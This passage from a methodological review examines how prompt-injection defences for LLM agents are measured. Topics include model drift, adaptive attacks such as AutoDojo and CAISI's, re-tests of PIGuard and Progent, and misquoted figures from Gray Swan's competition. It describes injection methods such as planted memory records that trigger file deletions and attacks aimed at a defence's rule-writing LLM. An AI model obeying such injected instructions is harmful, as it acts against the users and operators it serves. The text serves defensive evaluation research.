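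Conditions differed between models. Three could not process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 16.2%. GPT-5.1 was tested only in the last round. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. Participants also chose where to spend their time, but they didn't know which model was which, and most models were tested by between 130 and 160 people. The large gap between the first and last model is therefore probably real, while small gaps in the middle of the ranking are less reliable.

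A second experiment gives the most useful comparison of models over time. The researchers saved 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on the 13 models and two others, including Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Because the attacks were the same, a change of attacker can't explain the difference.

The comparison is still biased towards the newer model. Some of the saved attacks were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody had designed any for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers kept at most nine attacks for each model and scenario, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked again on that model and none on Gemini 3 Pro, removing them would leave rates of 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the direct effect of this selection can't explain the whole gap. But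 people who spent weeks attacking Gemini 3 Pro might well find weaknesses that the saved attacks missed.

The attacks often failed when repeated, even on the models they had originally beaten. At least half of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, about the same share as for some of the weaker models. Some of the repeat failures are due to chance. A set made up only of past successes includes some lucky ones, so its success rate will usually drop in a re-run even if the model hasn't changed. Someone who saves the attacks that beat a model in June and repeats them in September could mistake this drop for an improvement by the provider.

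The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but in the re-run Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher rates than Gemini. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed the most resistant, at 2.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues hope to publish quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. This would keep the competition relevant, since models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out too late for the first round. But the models, the scenarios and the attackers' skills would all change at once. If the best model scored 0.5% in one round and 0.3% in the next, readers couldn't tell from those scores alone whether agents had become safer. Including a few old models and scenarios in each new round would provide a basis for comparison.

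Figures that a developer publishes with each new model need the same care. A new model can be safer than the old one and still show a higher attack success rate if the developer hired better attackers or allowed more attempts. An easier test can likewise lower the rate even if the new model is less safe. For a useful comparison, both models should face the same test with the same number of attempts and, ideally, attackers who have adapted to each.

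### When the model behind a name changes

So far the researchers chose the new model themselves. A hosted model can also change without their knowledge.

The best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. It first reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that only changed its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to get much worse. The revised study included non-prime numbers and reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned a reported drop in working code, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code and the test counted the marks as errors.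 Both results showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but they were weaker evidence that its abilities had declined.

Something similar happened with prompt injection in 2026. In *Recognition Without Enforcement*, Leong (2026) gave agents a file-deletion tool and planted a record in their memory that falsely claimed the authority to order a deletion. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool. The first version, dated 31 August, reported that GPT-4.1-mini had obeyed one such record in 100% of trials in June but none of 50 differently worded records in August. It concluded that drift over time had eliminated the vulnerability.

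A revision in October corrects this. It also contains new results, which make the supposed improvement look very different:

| Date (2026) | Test of GPT-4.1-mini | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| June | One fixed attack | 100% |
| 14 August | Three sessions on the same day | 148 of 150, 146 of 150, 92 of 93 |
| August | 50 attack wordings, narrow scoring rule | 0% |
| August | The same responses, wider scoring rule | 41.4% |
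| 5 October | Ten new versions of the planted record | 150 of 150 |
| 7 October | Repeat of an earlier experiment | 150 of 150 |

The narrow rule counted a deletion only if the agent named the protected folder. In many trials, the agent instead deleted the parent folder, which counted as a successful defence under this rule. Across 29 models, the average attack success rate was 1.2% under the narrow rule and 12.9% when deleting a parent folder also counted. Leong fixed the narrow rule before collecting the data and chose the wider one afterwards, so the higher figure calls for some caution, although deleting the parent folder does delete the protected files inside it.

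A second apparent fall is harder to explain. In a related test, GPT-4.1-mini had to choose between conflicting instructions. It followed the dangerous one in 118 of 150 trials (78.7%) in June and in none of 2,414 in August. The two figures come from different campaigns, and the June trials all came from one narrow condition. Leong could not find the logs behind a broader June total and does not identify a cause. The provider may have changed the model, different servers may have handled the requests, or the tests may have differed too much to compare. The data are not yet public, so outsiders can't investigate further.

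Scores for other models also changed a lot. GPT-5.4's went from 100% in July to 0% on 19 August, but the script and the wording of the attack had also changed. In October, under yet another procedure, the model deleted files in all 150 trials. GPT-5.2's score went from 0% in July to 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later. In the revised paper, Leong treats these as differences between test periods and does not claim that time caused them. That is the right reading, because something besides the date changed in every comparison.

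There is better evidence that one model name can stand for several systems. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each answer, a code that identifies the server's configuration. In a test of GPT-4.1 with the same instructions and type of attack, the agent obeyed the attack in 16 of 74 trials (21.6%) under one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 (0.8%) under another. If the trials were independent, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. A score for "GPT-4.1" can therefore be an average over different configurations, and it can change when the provider sends more requests to one of them.

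Comparing success rates by fingerprint can also be misleading. GPT-4.1-nano had success rates of 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5% under three fingerprints, but each fingerprint covered a different set of test conditions. The mix of tasks could account for the whole difference, as it can between benchmark versions. The paper's first version had treated the difference as a sign that the server mattered.

To measure drift properly, a researcher would have to save the complete test, run it on fixed dates and, most importantly, keep every response. In one early experiment, Leong counted how often a model recognised that the record was forged by searching its responses for key phrases, but kept only the first few hundred characters of each response. When Leong repeated the experiment with full logs, GPT-4.1-mini's responses contained the phrases in all 150 trials, but mostly in sentences saying that the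 record was *not* forged. Nobody can now check the original responses for the same mistake.

### When a provider withdraws a model

Naming a dated snapshot of a model is the usual protection against unannounced changes to it. *Progent* does this for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but gives only the name "gemini-2.5-flash" for Google's model. That name alone doesn't identify the release that produced the results.

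OpenAI and Anthropic publish retirement dates for their models, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models in the DRIFT paper, from its own service in October 2025. Researchers can still rescore stored responses, but they can't try a new attack on an agent that runs on the model or rerun that agent on a repaired task.

The practical remedy is to test both the old and new models, with and without the defence, before the old one is retired. If the old undefended agent scores 40% and the new one 15% on the same cases, later readers will know how much of a defended agent's improvement to expect from the model. After the old model is retired, nobody can run this comparison to connect the two series of results.

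Failed requests to a model can also distort its security score. In the first version of Leong's paper, one result for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was based on 606 replies with a 404 ("not found") error. No model had answered, so the agent deleted no files, and the software recorded this as resistance to the attack. In another test, all 500 main trials of GPT-5.5 failed because the service rejected the temperature setting, and these too counted as failed attacks. Leong later repeated the GPT-5.5 trials with a different setting and marked the Gemini result as not measured.

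Open-weight models can still be used after their developers retire them. The developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. Two teams can confirm that they have the same weights by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the files. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models are therefore better suited than hosted ones to an experiment that others should be able to repeat in five years.

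The weights are only part of the set-up, however. Testers must also choose the software that runs the model, the format of its tool calls and the precision of its arithmetic. Teams often use compressed weights to save memory, and these differ numerically from the originals. Leong found no effect from compression, but the check was small and covered only one model.

In Leong's tests of Llama 3.3 70B, scores still varied widely between runs. The agent received a memory record that genuinely authorised a deletion, so the correct response was to carry it out. It did so in 0 of 100 trials in one run, 18 of 50 in another and 33 of 100 in a third. These results are weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests, because the runs repeated very few combinations of prompt and random seed (the number that sets the sequence of random choices). In another 33 responses in the third run, the model wrote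 a deletion command as ordinary text, which the software did not recognise as a tool call. Different software might have carried out those commands, which would have doubled the score.

The result also shows that an attack could misleadingly score zero because the conversation stopped too early. The test ended as soon as the model had received the memory record, and the model often reported what it had read and waited. When the researcher added a short message telling it to proceed, it carried out the authorised deletion in 50 of 50 trials. Publishing the weights doesn't help with this problem unless researchers also publish the exact conversation and the software around it.

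A test on an open-weight model also cannot replace a test on a hosted one. In the competition's re-run, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model at least 44% of the time. The organisers have published 95 of the attacks on Qwen and offer tests on the full set on request. Anyone can use the public attacks to repeat a test on Qwen, but these attacks failed on every closed model in the competition, so stopping them on a hosted model is little evidence that a defence works.

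## New attacks on defences already tested

A filter that deleted the exact sentences in a benchmark's attacks would reduce the attack success rate to 0% in every re-run, but would be almost useless against anyone who changed a few words.

Real filters are less crude, but static tests of them have the same limitation. Let S(a) be the success rate of attack a against a particular defended agent. A static test measures S(a₀) for one fixed attack a₀. An operator would rather know

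S*(B) = the largest S(a) over all attacks a that someone with budget B can find

The budget B covers the attacker's time, money, computing power and knowledge of the defence. Anyone can copy the fixed attack, so its score, S(a₀), can't be larger than S*(B), the highest score an attacker could achieve within that budget. A static score is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Repeating the test or adding more cases measures S(a₀) more precisely, but only a better attack can give information about how far S*(B) lies above it. An adaptive attack also gives only a lower limit, though usually a more realistic one.

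### CAISI's attacks on one model

Besides repeating attacks, CAISI's January 2025 work tested how well new ones worked against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, this model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks, and much better than the previous version. The test used no separate defence, so any resistance came from the model itself.

CAISI staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of Workspace user tasks, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%.

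Holding tasks back makes the result more convincing, because an attack refined on a few tasks might exploit some peculiarity of those tasks and fail on others. The new attacks also worked in Slack, Travel and Banking, although the team had developed them only for Workspace. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they attack.

Newer models do better, at least on the first attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attackers were different,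 but someone who saw only the 0.5% might not expect a rate as high as 63.0%.

### An automated attacker

Expert attackers are expensive, and another team of experts might get a different result. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to automate the attacks. The program keeps a list of injections, ranked by the number of cases in which each succeeded. In each round, an LLM reads the list and writes a new injection, which the program tests against the defended agent. After six rounds for each target, AutoDojo returns the best new injection.

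The LLM has general information about existing types of defence, but not about which one is running. It has no access to the agent's weights or reasoning, and its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded. Each injection has to work for several user tasks, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would ask.

An earlier version of the paper covered nine defences in AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments. The current version covers ten and adds three environments from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table gives the current results for GPT-4o-mini, one of five models tested, on the 389 AgentDojo cases. The static attack is the one usually used with AgentDojo.

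| Defence | Type | Benign utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
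| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 109 adaptive ones, dropping from a tie for first to sixth among the ten defences. The attack success rate against DataFilter rose by 21 percentage points. A developer who chose between these filters and Progent using only the static results could easily pick the wrong one.

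The search started from existing attacks, including two from other research papers. Used unchanged, those two are static attacks, however sophisticated, because they aren't adapted to the defence under test. They succeeded against PIGuard in 3.6% and 11.3% of cases, and against DataFilter in 4.9% and 2.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the injections to the defended agent.

In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, partly because Ma and colleagues required the search to return a newly written injection even if an existing one worked better. They wanted to measure what the new injections added. The static attack is also blunter, which helps it when the defence hardly interferes. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so the higher of the two figures is the better lower limit on a real attacker's success rate. For Spotlighting, that is the static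 attack's 51.7%, and it would be wrong to cite the adaptive attack's 46.8% as the success rate of a stronger attacker.

The 28.0% for PIGuard also depends on the model. On the other four models, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, it succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a defence and 4.6% with PIGuard, so the filter still prevented most attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the undefended rates were 0.3% for the static attack and 1.8% for the adaptive one, which are too low to compare defences.

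Ma and colleagues ran each test once and report no margins of error. They argue that one success is enough to show that an attack is possible, and they draw conclusions only from large gaps. That is reasonable for the rise from 0 to 109 successful attacks on PIGuard, but a difference of eight cases in a single run would not justify ranking ROPE above DRIFT.

### When the user leaves the choice to the agent

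PIGuard's average combines results that differ widely between tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves open. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others specify the action but leave a detail for the agent to look up, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. In the most open group, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as the tasks on a to-do list.

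In the earlier version of the paper, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard in 64.3% of the most open cases (27 of 42). The current version reports 54.2% (13 of 24). Both versions report 109 successes across all groups, so Ma and colleagues almost certainly kept the same runs and moved some user tasks to another group. They acknowledge that others might classify some of the tasks differently.

In the other two groups, the success rate is now 31.1% where the request is missing a detail and 17.3% where it is complete. The trend makes sense for a filter that looks for text resembling an instruction. If the user has asked the agent to follow a document, the filter has to distinguish the instructions the user wanted from the attacker's in the same document.

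The exact size of the effect is uncertain. With 24 cases, the Wilson interval around 54.2% runs from 35% to 72%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the cases share only a few user tasks. The adaptive attack's success rate against PIGuard also varied by environment, from 56.3% in Banking to 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in Travel. In the earlier classification, 27 of the 42 most open cases were in Banking and none were in Travel.

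Banking would be easier for the attacker even if its user tasks were more precise. The attacker's goals in Banking usually need only one call to a tool that the user's task already requires, whereas Travel goals often need several unrelated tools. Without a defence, the agent tried to use the attacker's tool in 84% of Banking cases and 52% of Travel cases. The 54.2% therefore partly reflects how easy the attacker's goals were.

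### Where the adaptive attack gained little

The search made little progress against system-level defences. On GPT-4o-mini, the number of successful attacks fell from 32 to 30 against Progent and from 25 to 17 against ROPE. It rose from 10 to 25 against DRIFT, which is a real deterioration if further runs confirm it, but the rate is still only 6.4%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 26.3% of user tasks with it, compared with 66.7% without a defence.

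This is what one would expect of defences that restrict the agent's actions, because rewording an injection doesn't make a forbidden payment permitted.

There are exceptions. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack beat Progent in five of the 24 most open cases, while the static attack beat it in one. On the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Progent kept the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7%, but benign utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7% (four of 60 tasks). ROPE did much better on the same tasks, with 2.9% attack success and 43.3% benign utility.

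The low rates may also reflect the kind of attack Ma and colleagues used. Their program could rewrite the injection but not change the attacker's goal. They note that an attacker who could choose a goal closer to what the user might plausibly want would have a more natural way past defences that restrict actions. So the results support the claim that rewording does little against these defences, but they don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who could also choose the goal.

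### A re-test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed for it. Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but an LLM writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. They aimed the attack at this LLM because it was the part most likely to be open to manipulation.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every injection task in that environment, and ran everything three times. They left out the Travel environment because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops.

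| Environment | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall against Progent than the static one, and the results hardly varied between runs. But Progent lowered average utility under the static attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many LLM calls for each task.

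The average percentages are based on only 17 successful static attacks and 13 successful adaptive ones, across three runs of the same 160 cases. The adaptive attack did worse in Slack but better in Banking, where successes rose from four to eight. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the Banking rise as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). The difference between four and eight successes could still be due to chance.

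Workspace contributes nothing to the comparison, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The researchers checked the record of a representative task and found that the injection had reached the agent, which ignored it and answered the user's question. They also found that the agent could carry out only three of the six Workspace injection tasks when asked directly.

More seriously, they never ran the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. They suspect that the changes meant to persuade the rule-writing LLM also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. A 2.6% success rate with Progent would be strong evidence for the defence if the attack succeeded in 50% of cases without it, but weak evidence if it succeeded in only 5%.

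AutoDojo makes this comparison on another model, GPT-4o-mini. Its adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent, a reduction of 85%, compared with 86% for the static attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers also tested adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Three teams have therefore tried to adapt attacks to Progent, and none has achieved a high success rate on average.

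This is encouraging but far from proof. Narisetty and colleagues state that they tested one defence on one weak model with one family of attack. They did not try attacks that use only the tools Progent already allows. Such attacks are realistic because the user's task sometimes needs the same tools as the attacker's, although Progent can also restrict a call's arguments. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the authors' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

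### Was the original score wrong?

Results like PIGuard's are common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success near zero.

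At least for PIGuard, the original score is a correct and repeatable measurement of performance against the static attack. Ma and colleagues ran that attack themselves and got 0.0% on all five models. The 28.0% comes from a stronger attack.

A paper's conclusion may need correcting even when every number in its tables is right. For example, a paper might report that "no AgentDojo attack succeeded in our test" and conclude that "our filter prevents prompt injection". If a new attack later gets through, the reported result is still true, but the conclusion, which the static test never supported, is false.

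In other cases the score may be wrong, for example because of a faulty security check. A claim of resistance to adaptive attacks may also rest on a half-hearted attempt to break the defence. Ma and colleagues mention a precedent from image recognition, where a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them adaptively. If another team succeeds much more often with the same budget and access, the original estimate of what such an attacker could do was too low.

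The new result can also be wrong, because an attack that improves by trial and error may exploit a weakness in the scoring rule rather than in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Four measurements would usually settle which explanation applies. Researchers should run the original attack and the new attack, each with and without the defence, on the same model, cases and harness. For PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the results are:

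| | No defence | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive attack | 52.4% | 28.0% |

The static attack still has a 0% success rate against PIGuard, which reproduces the original type of result. The adaptive attack is slightly weaker than the static one on the undefended agent, so it beat PIGuard by exploiting something PIGuard misses, not by being a better attack in general. If the static attack had succeeded in 20% of cases when the new team ran it, readers would have needed an explanation of the difference in software or set-up before attributing PIGuard's worse score to the new attack.

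A static score can still help an operator. Many real attackers probably copy existing attacks, and a filter that stops those with little overhead is worth having. Narisetty and colleagues also see value in filters as one layer among several. But an operator who relies on a filter as the only protection for a bank account needs to know how well it stops someone trying to get past it.

### Unequal attackers

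"Adaptive" covers attackers with very different resources.

| Test | Knowledge of the defence | Effort | Cases used for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No separate defence | Specialists from two government bodies | Held-back user tasks, then other environments |
| Ma and colleagues | General types only | Six rounds for each target | All cases, apparently including those used in the search |
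| Narisetty and colleagues | Full design | One hand-written template | A fixed set of 160 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Full design | Large computing resources, and a competition with over 500 people | The original papers' tests and some others |

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that takes. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors within 24 hours shouldn't count as secure. Ma and colleagues chose an attacker with few resources, which more closely matches someone who can post a review that an agent might read. Both choices are defensible, but a defence's success against the weaker attacker is little evidence that it would stop the stronger one.

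Budgets are also hard to convert into each other. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to refine a 20-token fragment. AutoDojo makes six rounds of changes, but each round tests the new injection on several user tasks. There is no obvious way to convert either amount into hours of a skilled person's work. More access doesn't always help either. When Ma and colleagues gave their program extra information, such as the defence's internal scores, it made little difference.

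Unequal budgets can reverse a comparison, as these made-up figures show:

| Attacker's budget | Attack success on defence A | Attack success on defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 queries | 60% | 20% |

Defence B is better at both budgets. But if A's developers stop after 10 queries and B's developers continue to 1,000, their papers will report attack success rates of 5% and 20%, and A will look four times as safe because it was tested less thoroughly. Publishing the success rate at several budgets would avoid this, since readers could compare two defences at a budget both papers used.

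Even an equal budget doesn't make a comparison completely fair, because an attack may suit one type of defence better than another. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They warn that their scores are not necessarily comparable between defences, so a ranking based on them could be wrong.

A paper that reports an adaptive score should therefore state what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback the attacker received, and how many queries, computing hours or working hours the attack took. It should also say whether the attacker could fall back on an existing attack, how many attempts counted towards the final score, and whether the final cases were new to the attacker. Next to the score, it should give the undefended agent's result under the same attack.

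A benchmark's name doesn't show whether the attacks were adapted to the defence being tested. For AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues released both a program that writes injections and a library of injections it has already written. Running the program against a new defence is an adaptive test, while replaying the library is a static one, because its injections were adapted to other defences. A later paper could report either result as "attack success on AutoDojo".

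## How figures change when others repeat them

Readers often find a defence's score in a secondary report, which is any restatement outside the document that first reported it, such as a later paper's table, a leaderboard or a talk. Someone can copy a figure exactly and still misreport it by taking it from an outdated version, giving it the name of another metric, leaving out a test condition, comparing it with results from a different set-up, or crediting it to the wrong source.

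### Outdated results and wrong sources

The latest version of a paper can still contain outdated statements. In the current AgentDojo paper, Debenedetti and colleagues say they focus on GPT-4o because it has the highest benign utility of the models they tested. That was true when they posted the first version, but the same part of the current paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most capable model. Someone who quotes the sentence about GPT-4o therefore repeats an old finding, even when citing the latest version.

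A figure can also become outdated because the model changes. Microsoft updated Phi-3 mini, a small open-weight model, without renaming it, and its benchmark scores rose considerably. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a survey of mistakes in security research with LLMs, notes that Microsoft published scores for both versions and identified the release. An older score for "Phi-3 mini" is still correct, but only for the weights before the update.

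A wrong source is harder to notice, because the number may still be correct. Inspect's page on Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark has a table headed "Original Paper Results", but according to the line below the heading, both rows come from the leaderboard. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a February 2025 date, three months after the paper's current text. The GPT-4o row could be mistaken for the paper's result, because two of its three figures match the paper's and the third differs by less than 0.1 points.

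A later author who trusts the heading would cite a 2024 paper for a result about a 2025 model, and readers who checked the paper would not find the result. Readers also can't tell from the heading how easily the figure could change, because the maintainers of a leaderboard can replace a row without keeping the old one visible. Naming the leaderboard and the date of the row would fix both problems.

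### A number under another metric's name

Wizwand's *Secure LLM Agent Task Completion on AgentDojo*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, puts Progent first with a score of 76.3. The title suggests that this number describes agents under attack, but it is Progent's benign utility. On the two metrics that do involve an attack, the order is reversed:

| Defence, with GPT-4o | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
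|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |
| DRIFT | 71.61% | 62% | 1.66% |

The gaps in the last two columns are too small to show that DRIFT is better. The larger danger is that readers will mistake 76.3% for the share of attacks blocked and conclude that Progent lets nearly a quarter of attacks through, although its attack success rate in the same row is 2.2%.

Different names for the same metric make such mistakes easier. Elsewhere on its site, Wizwand lists AgentDojo results under four names that all appear to mean benign utility ("Clean Utility", "Benign Utility", "Utility (No Attack)" and "BU"), presumably because it keeps each paper's wording.

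The "security" metric on Inspect's page counts attacks avoided, but the page adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite. A reader who took the two as the same would see the leaderboard's 7.31% targeted attack success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and conclude that the model resisted only 7% of attacks.

Some restatements merge several metrics into one. Stanford AIMS Lab marks each AgentDojo run in its database as simply correct or incorrect, over 1,081 items. That is the sum of the 949 security cases, 97 user tasks and 35 injection tasks in version 1.2.1 of the benchmark. If the lab did pool them, its average combines results from ordinary tasks, tasks under attack, and the attacker's goals given to the agent as direct requests. Doing the attacker's task would then presumably count as correct on some items and incorrect on others, so the percentage of "correct"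 runs would not measure either utility or security.

### When a condition gets lost

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to follow their system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, more reliably. They used AgentDojo as one of several tests, but reported results for only its easiest tasks (difficulty rating 1) because the benchmark is still hard for open models.

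| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 24.85% | 4.24% | 14 |
| Further training on better examples | 31.82% | 0.91% | 3 |
| The same, plus training on pairs of good and bad answers | 28.18% | 0.00% | 0 |

The last column is calculated. All six percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 330, but only the zero matches a whole number out of 629, so the test seems to have covered about half of the original benchmark.

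Mu and colleagues state the restriction in their description of the benchmark and again above the results. But a comparison table in a later paper may have room for only a name and a number, so the entry would become "AgentDojo: 0.00%", listed beside defences tested on all 629 or 949 cases. Even readers who suspected a missing condition could not correct for it, because its effect could go either way. A hijacked agent can carry out a simple goal more easily than a complicated one, so the full benchmark might even give a lower attack success rate.

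The entry would also omit the undefended result and the size of the test. Attacks succeeded against the undefended released model in only 4.24% of cases, so the training prevented 14 attacks. If the 0.00% were listed next to a GPT-4o agent's attack success rate of 47.69%, it would look like an improvement of almost 48 percentage points. By the rule of three, no successes in 330 independent cases is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.9%. The two trained versions differ by three successful attacks. If they were equally secure, all three would fall on the same version by chance in one test out of four.

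Mu and colleagues also describe the benchmark slightly inaccurately. They give it five sets of tasks, but the original has four; Inspect's version has five because it includes an extended Workspace. They define utility under attack as completing the user's task regardless of whether the attack succeeds, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues also require that there are no harmful side effects. This difference doesn't affect the last row of the table, where no attack succeeded, but up to 14 of the 82 completed tasks in the first row might not count under the original definition.

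Wizwand's page shows how much can disappear when results from different papers share a table. It identifies each test only by the defence and the base model, with no attack, model snapshot or benchmark version. It lists these attack success rates for Progent:

- 2.2% with GPT-4o
- 9.39% with GPT-4o-mini

The GPT-4o-mini figure matches a test that DRIFT's developers ran on Progent, a competing defence. Their paper did not test Progent on GPT-4o, so the 2.2% for that model must come from elsewhere, perhaps Progent's own paper, which changed some of AgentDojo's tasks and checks. The two figures may therefore differ because of the model, the tasks, the scoring or who configured the defence, and they do not establish that Progent works much better with the stronger model.

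### One competition, several success rates

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for attacking AI systems, held a month-long competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their operators' rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and in each job the attackers tried to cause a particular forbidden behaviour.

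In its conference abstract, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates near 100% for all tested agents. The preprint and the UK institute's website share a different abstract, which reports that nearly all agents broke the rules for most target behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

Both sentences describe a benchmark that the researchers built after the competition from 4,700 of its successful attacks. They counted how many of the 44 behaviours they could produce on each model with 1, 10 or 100 queries. They produced between 20% and 60% of the behaviours with one query, depending on the model, and close to 100% with ten queries on most models. The conference abstract gives the "near 100%" figure without the number of queries. The omission isn't an error, but a reader who took the figure as the chance that a single attack works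 would overestimate that chance by a factor of about two to five.

The preprint, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, contains enough detail to separate the rates that people might quote from this one project:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts in the competition |
| 12.7% | Successes as a share of user sessions in the competition |
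| 20–60% | Behaviours that the benchmark's attacks produced with one query, by model |
| Near 100% | Behaviours that the benchmark's attacks produced with 10 to 100 queries, for most models |
| 100% | Target behaviours for which participants found successful attacks on every model |

The first rate comes from dividing about 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts. The five rates are consistent with one another. The lowest is the most useful for estimating how much work participants did for each success, and the highest shows that no model was safe from people who had a month to attack it.

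The right figure to cite also depends on what "prompt injection" means. The preprint's abstract applies the term to all 1.8 million attempts, but in many of them the participant talked to the agent as its user. Only the indirect attacks, which planted instructions in data, are prompt injections in the narrower sense that AgentDojo tests. They succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Citing 12.7% as the success rate of planted instructions would understate it by more than half.

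Andy Zou, one of the organisers, also described the competition in a talk. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives several numbers that differ from the paper's:

| | Paper | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.8 million | More than 2 million |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 or over 62,000 | 60,000 |
| Agents or scenarios | 44 | 50 |
| Companies whose models took part | 8 named | 10 |
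| Success rate for each chat | Not given | 1 in 25 |

The paper's two counts of successful attacks, 62,000 and over 60,000, are compatible. The 50 agents could be 44 rounded up, or a count of something else. The two figures for attempts are harder to reconcile. Both refer to a competition that had already ended, so the total should not have grown. Perhaps Zou rounded up, or counted chats that the researchers later removed. The safer figure to cite is 1.8 million, because it comes from the written account.

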